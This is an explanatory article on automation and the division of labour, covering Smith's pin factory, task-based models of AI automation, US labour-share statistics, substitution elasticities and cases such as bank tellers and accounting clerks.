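# Automation and the division of labour: whether AI replaces human work, and what that means for income and purpose

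## Labour, capital, tasks and the division of labour

Automation is the use of machines for tasks that people used to do. The division of labour is the splitting of production into separate tasks done by different workers. Both let the same number of people produce more, and economists have treated them together since the eighteenth century. The division of labour gives each worker a narrower job, while automation can leave a worker without one. Earlier machines mostly took over physical and routine work. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to writing, programming, diagnosis and other work that requires judgment. Economists disagree about what would happen to wages if machines could do nearly all the work people are now paid to do.

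The classic example of the division of labour is pin-making. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) described a small workshop where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. They split the work into about eighteen operations, from drawing the wire to sticking the finished pins into paper, and some of the men did two or three operations each. Smith thought an untrained person making whole pins alone could hardly finish one in a day and certainly not twenty, so the ten men made at least 240 times as much together as they would have made separately.

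Smith gave three reasons for the gain. People get faster at a task they do all day. A blacksmith new to nail-making might turn out two or three hundred bad nails in a day, while boys whose only trade was nail-making made more than 2,300. Workers who stay at one operation also lose no time changing tools and places, or getting back into the work afterwards. Finally, they have machines, which Smith thought came largely from the division of labour itself, because a workman who concentrates on one simple operation is likely to find an easier way of doing it.

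The figure of 240 is far too high. Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011), in *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, examined the French technical writings that Smith used and found eight or nine separate trades, not eighteen. Smith had no data on the lone worker. A better baseline comes from the test for becoming a master pin-maker, in which the candidate made a thousand pins and did every operation himself. If that took half a day, one person could make about 2,000 pins in a full day, and the division of labour raised output 2.4 times. This estimate is rough, because the half day is a guess and the candidate used simpler tools, but it compares trained workers with each other, whereas Smith compared them with a novice.

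Peaucelle and Guthrie also describe an advantage of dividing work that Smith missed and the English mathematician Charles Babbage later pointed out. In the French pin trade, men earned 10 to 18 sols a day and women 4 to 8, depending on the operation. An employer who hired one person to make whole pins would have had to pay the top rate for all of that person's time. Dividing the work let employers pay the top rate only for the difficult parts.

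Once each operation has its own worker and its own cost, an employer can work out whether a machine would do it more cheaply. The machine is also easier to design, since a device that sharpens wire is much simpler than one that makes a whole pin. Smith told of a boy who tied a string to the valve of an early steam engine so that it would open and shut without him, though a later editor of the book called the story largely mythical. A better-documented case is the machine that the American physician John Howe had working by 1841, which took in wire and turned out whole pins. According to the National Museum of American History's *Patent Model of a Pin Making Machine*, one such machine could make 24,000 pins in an eleven-hour day, as many as five of Smith's men, though Smith's men also packed their pins. Buyers wanted to see the heads and the points, so the pins had to be packed through ridges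 in a paper holder, and the University of Houston's *Pins* recounts that Howe needed a long time to mechanise that step. Until he did, he sent the pins out to people who worked slowly and beyond his control.

### Tasks and who performs them

Economists now use "task" to mean a piece of work that a person or a machine can perform, and "job" to mean a bundle of tasks. Labour is the work people do in production, such as the work of the packers. Capital here means the things people have produced in order to produce other things, such as machines (including Howe's), buildings, software and computers. In everyday speech it often means money.

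Models of automation divide work into tasks and assign each one to labour or capital. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), either labour or capital does a given task, never both, depending on their relative efficiency. Suppose a clerk earns 30 dollars an hour and processes 20 invoices in that time, so each invoice costs 1.50 dollars. Software that does the same work for one dollar per invoice will take over the task, but software that costs two dollars per invoice will not, even if it works perfectly. The outcome also depends on the wage. If the clerk's pay fell to 18 dollars an hour, each invoice would cost 90 cents and the clerk would keep the task in both cases. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) adds a technical threshold that separates the tasks capital can perform from those that still need a person.

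Automation happens when a machine performs a task that a person used to perform. Augmentation happens when a machine makes a person more productive at a task they still perform. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The "Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to follow the work and instruct the wearer, so an airline can hire anyone who can handle basic tools and follow directions. The "Assistant" uses a trained mechanic's photographs, diagnostic data and notes to recommend tests and procedures. Both tools leave a person in the aircraft bay, but the Automator takes over the diagnosis, which was a large part of what made a mechanic's training worth paying for (median pay in the United States was 79,000 dollars in 2024). A single product can both automate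 and augment, as the Assistant does when it also completes the required paperwork.

Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has several definitions. OpenAI describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI exists when AI could do each kind of valuable work in a person's place with some finite amount of compute. That includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. The difference between most work and all work matters for wages because people keep any work that AI cannot do at all, and the price of that work can rise.

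Restrepo defines AGI by what work can be automated, but some of that work may not be worth automating. If an hour of therapy took 500 dollars' worth of compute and a human therapist charged 150, the therapist would keep the patients. AGI in this sense means knowing how to use compute to do the work, and compute may be scarce.

### Output, pay and the labour share

A production function states how much output an economy, or a single firm, gets from given amounts of its inputs. With *K* for capital, *L* for labour and *Y* for output:

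*Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*)

Take a bakery with two ovens and four bakers that makes 400 loaves a day. A second bakery just like it would make another 400. This property, that doubling every input doubles the output, is constant returns to scale:

*F*(2*K*, 2*L*) = 2 × *F*(*K*, *L*)

Adding bakers without adding ovens is different. A fifth baker has to share the two ovens with the other four and might raise output from 400 loaves to 460. Those extra 60 loaves are the marginal product of labour, the output gained from one more worker while everything else stays the same:

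Marginal product of labour = *F*(*K*, *L* + 1) − *F*(*K*, *L*)

If a loaf brings in 3 dollars after the cost of flour and fuel, the fifth baker adds 180 dollars a day. The bakery will not pay more than that, and if it pays much less, a rival can make money by offering more. The same limit applies to all five bakers because they are interchangeable, and the bakery would lose 180 dollars of output whichever one left. Pay in a competitive market therefore tends towards the marginal product, which is 60 loaves here, rather than the average, which is 92. Restrepo's model assumes both constant returns and competitive pay. Actual employers sometimes have few rivals and can pay less.

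The bakery now takes in 1,380 dollars a day and pays 900 of it to its bakers. The remaining 480 goes to whoever owns the ovens. The fraction paid for work, 0.65 in this case, is the labour share, and the rest is the capital share. For a whole economy the US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the compensation that workers earn in a period by the output of the same period. (Its *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series has the American share at 0.678 in 1987.) With *w* for average pay and *s* for the labour share, the definition is:

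*s* = (*w* × *L*) / *Y*

Multiplying both sides by *Y*/*L* gives average pay:

*w* = *s* × (*Y* / *L*)

Average pay equals output per worker times the labour share. If output per worker is 150,000 dollars a year and the labour share is 0.6, average pay is 90,000 dollars. If new machines then double output per worker to 300,000 dollars while the labour share halves to 0.3, average pay is still 90,000. Capital income per worker rises from 60,000 dollars to 210,000, so the owners of capital receive the entire gain. If the labour share fell only to 0.4, average pay would rise to 120,000 dollars, and if it fell to 0.2, average pay would drop to 60,000.

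Because the equation follows from the definition of the labour share, it holds in every economy and under every theory. It does not explain why the share changes, but it does show that pay can rise while the labour share falls, as long as output per worker grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. The bureau's *Estimating the U.S. labor share* applies the same reasoning to the gap between growth in productivity and growth in hourly pay, which widens when the labour share declines. The equation gives average pay only for people who have work, so the result can be high even when many people have lost their jobs or a few very high salaries pull up the mean.

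### Substitutes and complements

The effect of new machines on the labour share depends on how easily one input can replace another. Butter and margarine are substitutes, so many people switch to margarine when butter gets more expensive. Left and right shoes are complements, so people buy them in equal numbers even if one gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital measures how easily machines can replace workers. It is the percentage increase in machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is 0.5.

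When machines become cheaper, the labour share falls if the elasticity is above one and rises if it is below one. At 2, firms buy so many more machines that spending on them grows faster than the wage bill. At 0.5, firms buy only a few more, at a lower relative price, so the wage bill grows faster than spending on machines. Better and cheaper machines can therefore raise workers' share of income, provided that firms cannot easily use them in place of workers. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above.

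Models of automation use the elasticity of substitution at two levels, within tasks and between them. Within a task that a machine can perform, people and machines are perfect substitutes, since a processed invoice is the same whoever processed it. Substitution between tasks is much harder, as extra sharpening can't make up for a pin without a head. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* sets the elasticity between tasks at one and gives every task an equal part of total spending. Within a sector, the labour share therefore equals the fraction of tasks that people still perform. The share is 0.6 if machines perform four tasks in ten, and 0.3 if they perform seven. These are the two shares in the example above, so if an economy went from four to seven, its output per worker would have to more than double before average pay rose.

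When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, automation has two opposing effects on the labour share. Machines take over more tasks, which lowers it. They also improve at the tasks they already perform, which makes those tasks cheaper and shifts spending towards the tasks people still do, and this raises it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task as data about it accumulate. In this model, the first effect is stronger, so capital's share grows. That result depends on machines improving at the next tasks to be automated about as quickly as at those they already perform. If they improved much more slowly at the next tasks, labour's share could rise instead.

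### Work, income and how people live

Debates about AI and jobs often mix three questions: who does the work, who gets the income, and what people do with their lives. Technology and relative cost determine who does each task. Income depends on marginal products and on ownership. In the example where pay stayed at 90,000 dollars, the owners of capital gained 150,000 dollars per worker. If the workers had owned the machines, for instance through a pension fund, they would have received that money too. Income does not determine how people spend their days or whether anyone needs them. A pensioner has an income without a job, and someone who nurses a parent at home works without pay. Smith credited the division of labour with spreading wealth to the lowest ranks of society, but he also warned that spending a life on a few simple operations dulls the mind.

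## Why human labour has counted as the main productive input

The claim that labour is the main input to production can mean that workers receive most of the income, that output would collapse without them, that the number of workers is harder to increase than the number of machines, or that growth depends on human ideas. An input can meet one of these tests and fail another. For example, a modern economy would collapse without electricity, but electricity suppliers receive only a small share of the income.

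### Labour's share of income

John Maynard Keynes in 1939 called the stability of labour's share of income "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that it was surprising because economists since David Ricardo had expected the share to change with the quantity and quality of other inputs, and businesses had added enormous amounts of machinery. The bureau's quarterly series starts in 1947 and covers American businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy. From then until the end of the century, labour's share fell by only about two percentage points.

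After that, labour's share fell much faster, from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) to 56.0 percent at the end of 2011. It recovered a little, then fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

Other series give different levels. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) cite a fall in labour's share from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. The 1987 figure matches the bureau's annual series for private business, which divides pay by the combined cost of labour and capital. Scheid (2026) reports that the share averaged only 62.4 percent in the 1980s on the quarterly series, so comparing 67.8 with 52.8 percent overstates the fall by about five points.

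Some of the fall also comes from how the quarterly series treats self-employed people. A plumber with her own business earns a single income from her work and from her van and tools. The bureau assumes she earns the same hourly pay as employees in the sector and counts the rest as income from capital. If she makes 120,000 dollars in 2,000 hours and employees average 45 dollars an hour, 90,000 dollars count as labour income and 30,000 as capital income. If she makes only 70,000 dollars, her labour income is still 90,000 and her capital income is minus 20,000. The method gave the self-employed as a group negative capital income in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, so it probably overstated labour's share at the time.

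The error has since shrunk or reversed. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, estimate that the method assigned less than a fifth of self-employed income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, whose work the Bureau of Labor Statistics reviews, traced about a third of the decline they studied to this assumption.

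DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, also object to counting everything workers do not receive as owners' income. Of each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026, employees received 50.4 cents in pay and benefits. After-tax profits, interest and rent came to nearly 17 cents, and the self-employed received 6.7 cents. Another 17 cents or so covered depreciation, the wear on buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents went to the government in sales taxes, tariffs, corporate taxes and similar charges. Employees received 68.3 percent of what was left after subtracting depreciation and these taxes. That is lower than the 75 percent of the 1970s but close to the 69 percent of the late 1940s.

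This net measure is useful for showing who has income to spend, while the gross measure is better for comparing pay with productivity. The net figures somewhat overstate labour's share because they count pay before income tax but profits after corporate tax. Adding corporate tax back to profits would lower labour's share today to about 66 percent, though it would lower the earlier figures too. Even in DiSalvo and York's figures, the part that clearly goes to capital rose from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent in 2026.

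Workers therefore still receive most of the income on the net measure and slightly more than half on the bureau's. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a figure below half, but that figure covers only employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross income and excludes self-employment income. On that measure, 2026 could become the only year since 1929 with a share below 50 percent.

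### Why the share fell

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman studied more than 50 countries and attributed about half of the decline in labour's share of income to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Their explanation works only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is above one. Autor and Kausik estimate the American elasticity at 0.92, and at that value cheaper machines alone would slightly raise labour's share. Technology could still be responsible, because machines may have taken over whole tasks, which can lower the share even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Robert Lawrence offers another mechanism. If new methods make each worker as productive as two used to be, the economy has in effect gained labour faster than machines, and when the two are complements, the one that grows faster loses income share.

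Globalisation can lower labour's share of income without any new machines. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin point to firms that import the most labour-intensive parts of their products. The wages for making those parts go to workers abroad, so a larger fraction of the income that remains at home goes to capital.

Market power is the third main explanation. A firm with few rivals can raise prices or hold down pay, which increases its profits even if the same people keep doing the same tasks. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed industry concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power alongside technology in a November 2026 speech. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr also said that the decline in labour's share persists after adjusting for how statisticians divide income between labour and capital. Autor and Kausik argue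 that automation can lower labour's share while raising wages, whereas market power lowers both.

AI cannot have started a decline that was under way by 2001. In Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, restraint in hiring and capital spending. The latest drop also has a more ordinary cause, which is easier to see with the labour share in this form:

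Labour share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, faster than output per hour, which rose at 1.4 percent. But the price of output rose at a rate of 7.0 percent, so labour's share fell at an annual rate of about 5.3 percent, or roughly 0.7 of a percentage point in the quarter. Hours worked grew slightly. One quarter is weak evidence about the long decline, but in this one labour's share seems to have fallen because prices rose faster than pay, not because machines suddenly replaced workers.

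### Pay and contribution

A large share of income does not prove a large contribution. In a competitive market the two are connected, but only for small changes. If pay equals the marginal product, then 1 percent more labour raises output by a percentage equal to labour's share:

(marginal product of labour × *L*) / *Y* = (*w* × *L*) / *Y* = *s*

With a labour share of 0.6, 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent, while 1 percent more capital raises it by 0.4 percent. Labour is the main input in this limited sense, but the formula does not give the effect of removing labour altogether. The bakery with five bakers and two ovens would lose 60 of its 460 loaves if one baker left, and all 460 if it lost either every baker or both ovens. Removing an input entirely therefore cannot show which of the two matters more.

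Whether an economy would really produce nothing without labour depends on the elasticity of substitution. Autor and Kausik use a standard production function in which *A* is the level of technology, *α* is the weight of capital and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*):

*Y* = *A* × [*αK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Suppose the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, and *α* is 0.5. Removing all the labour leaves a quarter of the output if the elasticity is 2, and nothing if it is one or less. The estimate of 0.92 implies that output would fall to zero without labour, but it comes from decades in which the United States always had plenty of workers, so it is a weak guide to an economy with none. Automation can also change the formula by raising *α*, which Autor and Kausik interpret as capital's share of tasks. If *α* reached one, labour would drop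 out of the formula and output would be *A* × *K*.

The labour theory of value, which Ricardo and later Karl Marx developed, instead attributes the value of the bakery's bread to the work of baking it and the past work of building the ovens. For Marx, owners' income is value that workers created but were not paid for. Economists who reason from marginal products reply that another oven yields more loaves whoever built it, and that somebody had to give up spending to pay for it. They also point to goods whose prices do not follow the labour in them, such as wine that gains value while it lies in a cellar, a problem Ricardo himself recognised. An automated economy would be even harder for the theory to explain. Marx held that machines only pass on the value of the labour that went into them, so a factory that machines built and ran would add almost no new value, even though people would still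 want its products.

The marginal product view is more useful for predicting pay, but it does not show that owners deserve their income. An oven adds loaves, and its owner gets paid because he owns it. The marginal product view also assumes that employers compete. If the bakery were the only employer in town, it might pay each baker 120 dollars a day instead of 180. The bakers would produce as much as before, but labour's share would fall from 65 percent to 43.

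An important input can also earn a small share of income because it is abundant. Computers are now in almost every workplace, but Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that information technology's share of the income of American businesses has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent since the 1980s. Computers became cheaper about as fast as firms bought more of them.

### What happened to muscle power

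Mechanical power went through the same change much earlier. For most of history, people supplied much of it by digging, carrying, grinding and rowing. A fit adult can sustain about 75 watts through a working day. This figure and the others in the table are rough, and individual mills and engines varied widely.

| Source of power | Steady output | People needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 75 watts | 1 |
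| Horse | 750 watts | 10 |
| Small watermill | 3 kilowatts | 40 |
| Steam engine in a mill, 1780s | 7.5 kilowatts | 100 |
| Generator in a large modern power station | 1 gigawatt | 13 million |

In an eight-hour day a person delivers about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same energy from the grid costs 9 cents, which is roughly all that an employer with a motor would pay for human power and nothing else. The United States generates more than 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, about 12,000 for each resident. Someone who did 250 days of hard physical work would deliver 150. Even if every American did so, their muscles would supply little more than 1 percent as much energy as the power stations do. (Much of the electricity goes to heat, light and computing, but the comparison also leaves out the fuel in cars, lorries and aircraft.)

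People stopped being the main source of mechanical energy long ago. Labour nevertheless kept around 60 percent of income through most of the twentieth century, because engines supplied force but could not direct it. The boy in Smith's story about the early steam engine opened and shut a valve, which took attention and hardly any strength. Other workers fed material into machines, handled parts of irregular shape and noticed when something had gone wrong. Cheap power made this work more valuable. A person who drives an excavator can move far more earth in a day than a person with a shovel, but somebody still has to decide where to dig. Horses lost most of their work because they provided little besides power.

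Estimates of how much employers pay for skill fit this account. *Measuring Labor's Share* (Krueger, 1999) divides American labour income into payment for "raw labor" and payment for human capital, the skills people gain through education and experience. It estimates that raw labour received 12 to 13 percent of national income between 1959 and 1979 but only 5 percent by 1996. Raw labour includes more than physical strength, since even an untrained person can see, speak and follow instructions, but most labour income by 1996 was a return on skill.

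When steam and electric machines took over heavy work, people kept their income by moving to work that needed control, dexterity and judgment. This shows that wages can survive the loss of one kind of work, as long as people can do another kind that is worth paying for. AI and robots are attempts to automate control, dexterity and judgment as well.

### Korinek's three ages

Pay depends on how scarce an input is as well as on what it does. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, divides economic history into three ages by the input that limits production. The table follows his *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024).

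| Age | Technology | Limiting input | Reproducible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Stagnant | Land | Labour |
| Industrial | Drives growth | Labour | Capital |
| AI | Accelerating | Neither labour nor capital | Capital and labour |

The first age is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows when food is plentiful. A better harvest let more children survive, and the larger population then had to live off the same land. Each additional worker added less to the harvest, so pay fell back towards subsistence. Most people were poor even though labour was just as necessary as it is now.

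With industrialisation, equipment became the input that could multiply quickly. When a new oven earns more than it costs, bakeries order more ovens, and competition between them drives the return on an oven down towards its cost. The supply of bakers can't grow in the same way, because families do not have children in response to this year's wages and a child takes about two decades to become a worker. Bakeries with new ovens therefore have to compete for existing bakers, and much of the gain from better equipment goes to wages. This is the best argument for calling labour the main input in the industrial age, and it explains why wages grew along with the stock of machines.

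In the third age machines can do the work of people. Korinek writes *M* for these machines and adds them to the number of human workers:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Suppose an economy has 100 million workers and 900 million machines that can each do the same work as a person. People then make up a tenth of the effective workforce. If firms double the number of machines, that share falls to about a twentieth, and firms can keep adding machines. Eventually output depends on capital alone, as in the formula *A* × *K* above. In this sense, labour becomes reproducible even though the number of people hardly changes.

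Korinek lists land, energy, raw materials and original works of art among the things that would still be scarce, along with intellectual property, which is scarce only because the law makes it so. Computers and robots would also still have a price. A later lecture, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), includes the "human touch" among the limiting inputs, for work in which customers want a person. The third age is a forecast that depends on machines being able to replace people in nearly all work. If they can replace people in only nine tasks out of ten, the remaining task can keep labour scarce.

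### Ideas and growth

Long-run growth in output per person requires something besides more workers and machines. Doubling both the bakers and the ovens leaves each baker with the same output. Adding only ovens helps until each baker has more than he can use. A better recipe can raise output per baker in every bakery at the same time, because it only has to be invented once.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, treats ideas as the source of long-run growth and talented people as the scarce input. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet did not noticeably speed up that growth, but Jones suggests that it might have slowed without a steady supply of such inventions.

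The argument makes human minds central to growth, but it doesn't explain most workers' pay. A baker may use a new recipe without having invented it, and inventors usually receive only part of the value of what they discover. Labour's share of income is therefore a poor measure of how much growth depends on people. It could fall while human researchers remained essential, or stay high for a time after machines had begun to do most of the inventing. In Jones's faster scenario, billions of AI research assistants work on better chips, robots and medicines, so the supply of new ideas would depend much less on the number of talented people.

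## When machines replace a worker and when they make one more productive

When engines took over heavy work, people kept their income because cheap power made the rest of their work more valuable. Whether workers in a particular trade fare as well under automation depends on which tasks remain for them and how much more customers buy once the product gets cheaper. Economists analyse these effects with the task model, in which each task goes to whichever is cheaper, the worker or the machine.

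### The task model

Joseph Zeira built an early version in 1998. In his model, countries with high wages automate work that people in poorer countries still do by hand. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied the idea to computers in 2003. Computers at the time could do only routine tasks, such as reconciling a bank statement, which follow rules a programmer can write down. People kept the tasks whose rules nobody can fully state, such as calming an angry customer.

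Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects of technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over workers' tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for tasks that people still do when lower costs let customers buy more of the product or spend the savings elsewhere. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when technology creates new tasks for people.

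In the earlier example, 25 invoice clerks process a million invoices a year at 1.50 dollars each, which costs their company 1.5 million dollars. If the company switches to software that costs 1.40 dollars per invoice, all 25 clerks lose the task and the company saves 100,000 dollars a year, less than the pay of two clerks. If the software costs ten cents per invoice, the clerks still lose the task, but the company saves 1.4 million dollars. That would pay for 23 people if the company and its customers spent all of it on other people's work. If the company also hired people for something nobody did before, such as investigating suspicious payments that the software flags, that would add a reinstatement effect.

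Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology like the 1.40-dollar software, which is just good enough to replace people but hardly any cheaper than they are. Self-checkout tills and automated phone menus are common examples. So-so automation is worse for workers than excellent automation because it displaces just as many of them but creates very little new demand.

In the United States, employment has grown more slowly since the late 1980s than in the decades before. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks for workers and slower productivity growth. They inferred the changes in tasks from industry data rather than observing them directly, relying largely on changes in labour's share of each industry's income. Imports or market power can also lower that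 share.

The standard model assigns each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) instead let firms choose how accurate an AI system should be. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may settle for a system that handles the easy cases and pay people to handle the rest. They applied this model to 420 computer vision tasks in 263 occupations, and asked 3,778 people who knew the work how accurate each task had to be. When each firm paid for its own system, it was worthwhile to automate about 11 percent of this work, measured by pay, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

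Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be permanent, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When all the firms with the same task shared the cost of one system, many more tasks were worth automating, and the system usually did the large majority of each. AI companies already sell one model to millions of customers, so the share of each task left to people could become small.

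### Demand for the product

Imagine that 100 people make 1,000 chairs a week, and a new tool halves the labour needed per chair. Labour is the only cost, and competition forces the makers to pass on the saving, so the price halves too. How many more chairs customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, written *ε* here, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies sales by 2<sup>*ε*</sup>. Each chair now takes half the labour, so:

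New employment = old employment × 2<sup>*ε*</sup> / 2

| Price elasticity of demand | Chairs sold per week | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |

When a tool makes each worker twice as productive, employment doubles if the elasticity of demand is 2, stays the same if it is 1, and falls by about 29 percent if it is 0.5. So nobody can tell from the technology alone whether a trade will lose jobs.

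The example is more favourable to workers than most real trades, where labour is only part of the cost. If wages make up half the price of a chair, halving the labour lowers the price by only a quarter. Even at an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 78 percent and employment falls by 11 percent. Employment would hold steady only at an elasticity of about 2.4. A maker without rivals might not cut the price much.

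*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a simulated labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points at 8. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in each case. In the chair example, an elasticity of 1.5 would have raised employment by 41 percent. The results differ because the simulated AI workers fill whole positions, so people keep their jobs only if firms create enough positions for both. At the lowest elasticity, reduced hiring accounted for more job losses than dismissals did, so displacement can be large even when layoffs are few.

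### The tasks that remain

When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, she has more time for the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains this with a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one bad step spoils the whole product. Suppose a worker spends four hours on each of two tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine takes over one task, she can spend all eight hours on the other, and output is eight times the quality of the machine's work. Output rises as long as the machine's quality is above 2, which is half the quality she achieved on that task.

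This result holds only if extra time keeps improving the work. Four more hours with a client may well improve a consultant's work, but a lorry driver cannot double the quality of a delivery by spending twice as long on it.

The worker's advantage also ends when a machine takes over her last task. Imas gives the example of a firm that could automate a task for ten million dollars. The investment may not be worthwhile if the worker has nineteen other tasks, because the firm must keep paying her, but if the task is the only one left, the firm saves her entire wage. Jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking and warehouse picking, are therefore at greater risk than jobs with many, even if AI can already help with more of the work in the jobs with many. This also means that someone's pay could rise for years as machines took over one task after another, then collapse when they took over the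 last.

### Expertise

Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks to automation and fare very differently. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the outcome depends on whether automation removes the simple tasks or the difficult ones. They define expertise as the ability to perform specific tasks, which commands higher pay when few people have it. They assume that people who can do a difficult task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks.

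If software takes over the simple tasks in a job, the remaining work is harder on average. Each worker produces more, fewer people qualify, and the wage rises. If software takes over the hardest tasks, people who could not do the job before now can. Employment grows, but the newcomers compete with existing workers and the wage falls.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did mostly routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping but still solved problems. Their average pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 an hour to $18 by 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Computers took over inventory clerks' record-keeping and price calculations, leaving them to count stock and fill shelves. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

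To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official American job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, grouped into 303 occupations. They used a language model to convert each task description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as new. To measure expertise, they treated rare words that belong to one field, such as "conduit" in an electrician's tasks, as a sign of specialised knowledge.

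Wages rose in occupations where the remaining and new tasks required more expertise. An increase in expertise of one standard deviation went with about 18 percent higher pay, and a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 percent higher pay. Employment was 5 percent lower where expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, but 14 percent higher where the number of tasks rose by 10 percent.

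Correlations like these could have many causes, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost every routine task it had in 1977. Relative pay fell in occupations where this calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain. That would explain why computers reduced employment in routine occupations without consistently reducing pay in them.

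The evidence is better for wages than for employment. In the full sample, the predicted change in expertise had no statistically significant effect on employment. An effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators. Their model assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines cannot do, but these four kept hardly any. If AI and robots can do both simple and difficult tasks, more occupations could shrink in the same way.

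Changes in expertise alone explain only about 3.5 percent of the variation in wage growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson could not establish how much of the change in pay came from changes in what existing workers earned and how much came from different people entering the job. They also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers needed only so much accounting, rather than because too few people qualified.

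Automation can affect the same occupation in opposite ways at different times. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe how Amazon's inventory systems first removed most of the thinking from warehouse work, which let the company hire huge numbers of people to do it. Amazon's robots are now taking over the physical tasks, and the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and much scarcer.

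### Tellers, weavers and programmers

Bank tellers are often cited as an example of automation that did not destroy jobs. Cash machines took over their most common tasks, yet the number of American tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine*. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains that the machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, so banks opened more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 percent. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time advising customers and selling them financial products.

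Those figures do not quite support the story. Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so urban banks would have ended up with about 7 percent fewer tellers even with the new branches. Some of those branches also opened because American lawmakers were lifting restrictions on where banks could have branches, not because of cash machines.

The growth in teller jobs did not last either. Only 339,200 remained in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects that the number will fall another 13 percent by 2035. It attributes the decline mainly to online banking and branch closures. A customer who withdrew cash from a machine might still go inside to ask about a loan, but one who deposits a cheque by phone has no reason to visit. Cash machines took over some of the tellers' tasks and made the others more valuable, until online banking removed the need for the branch.

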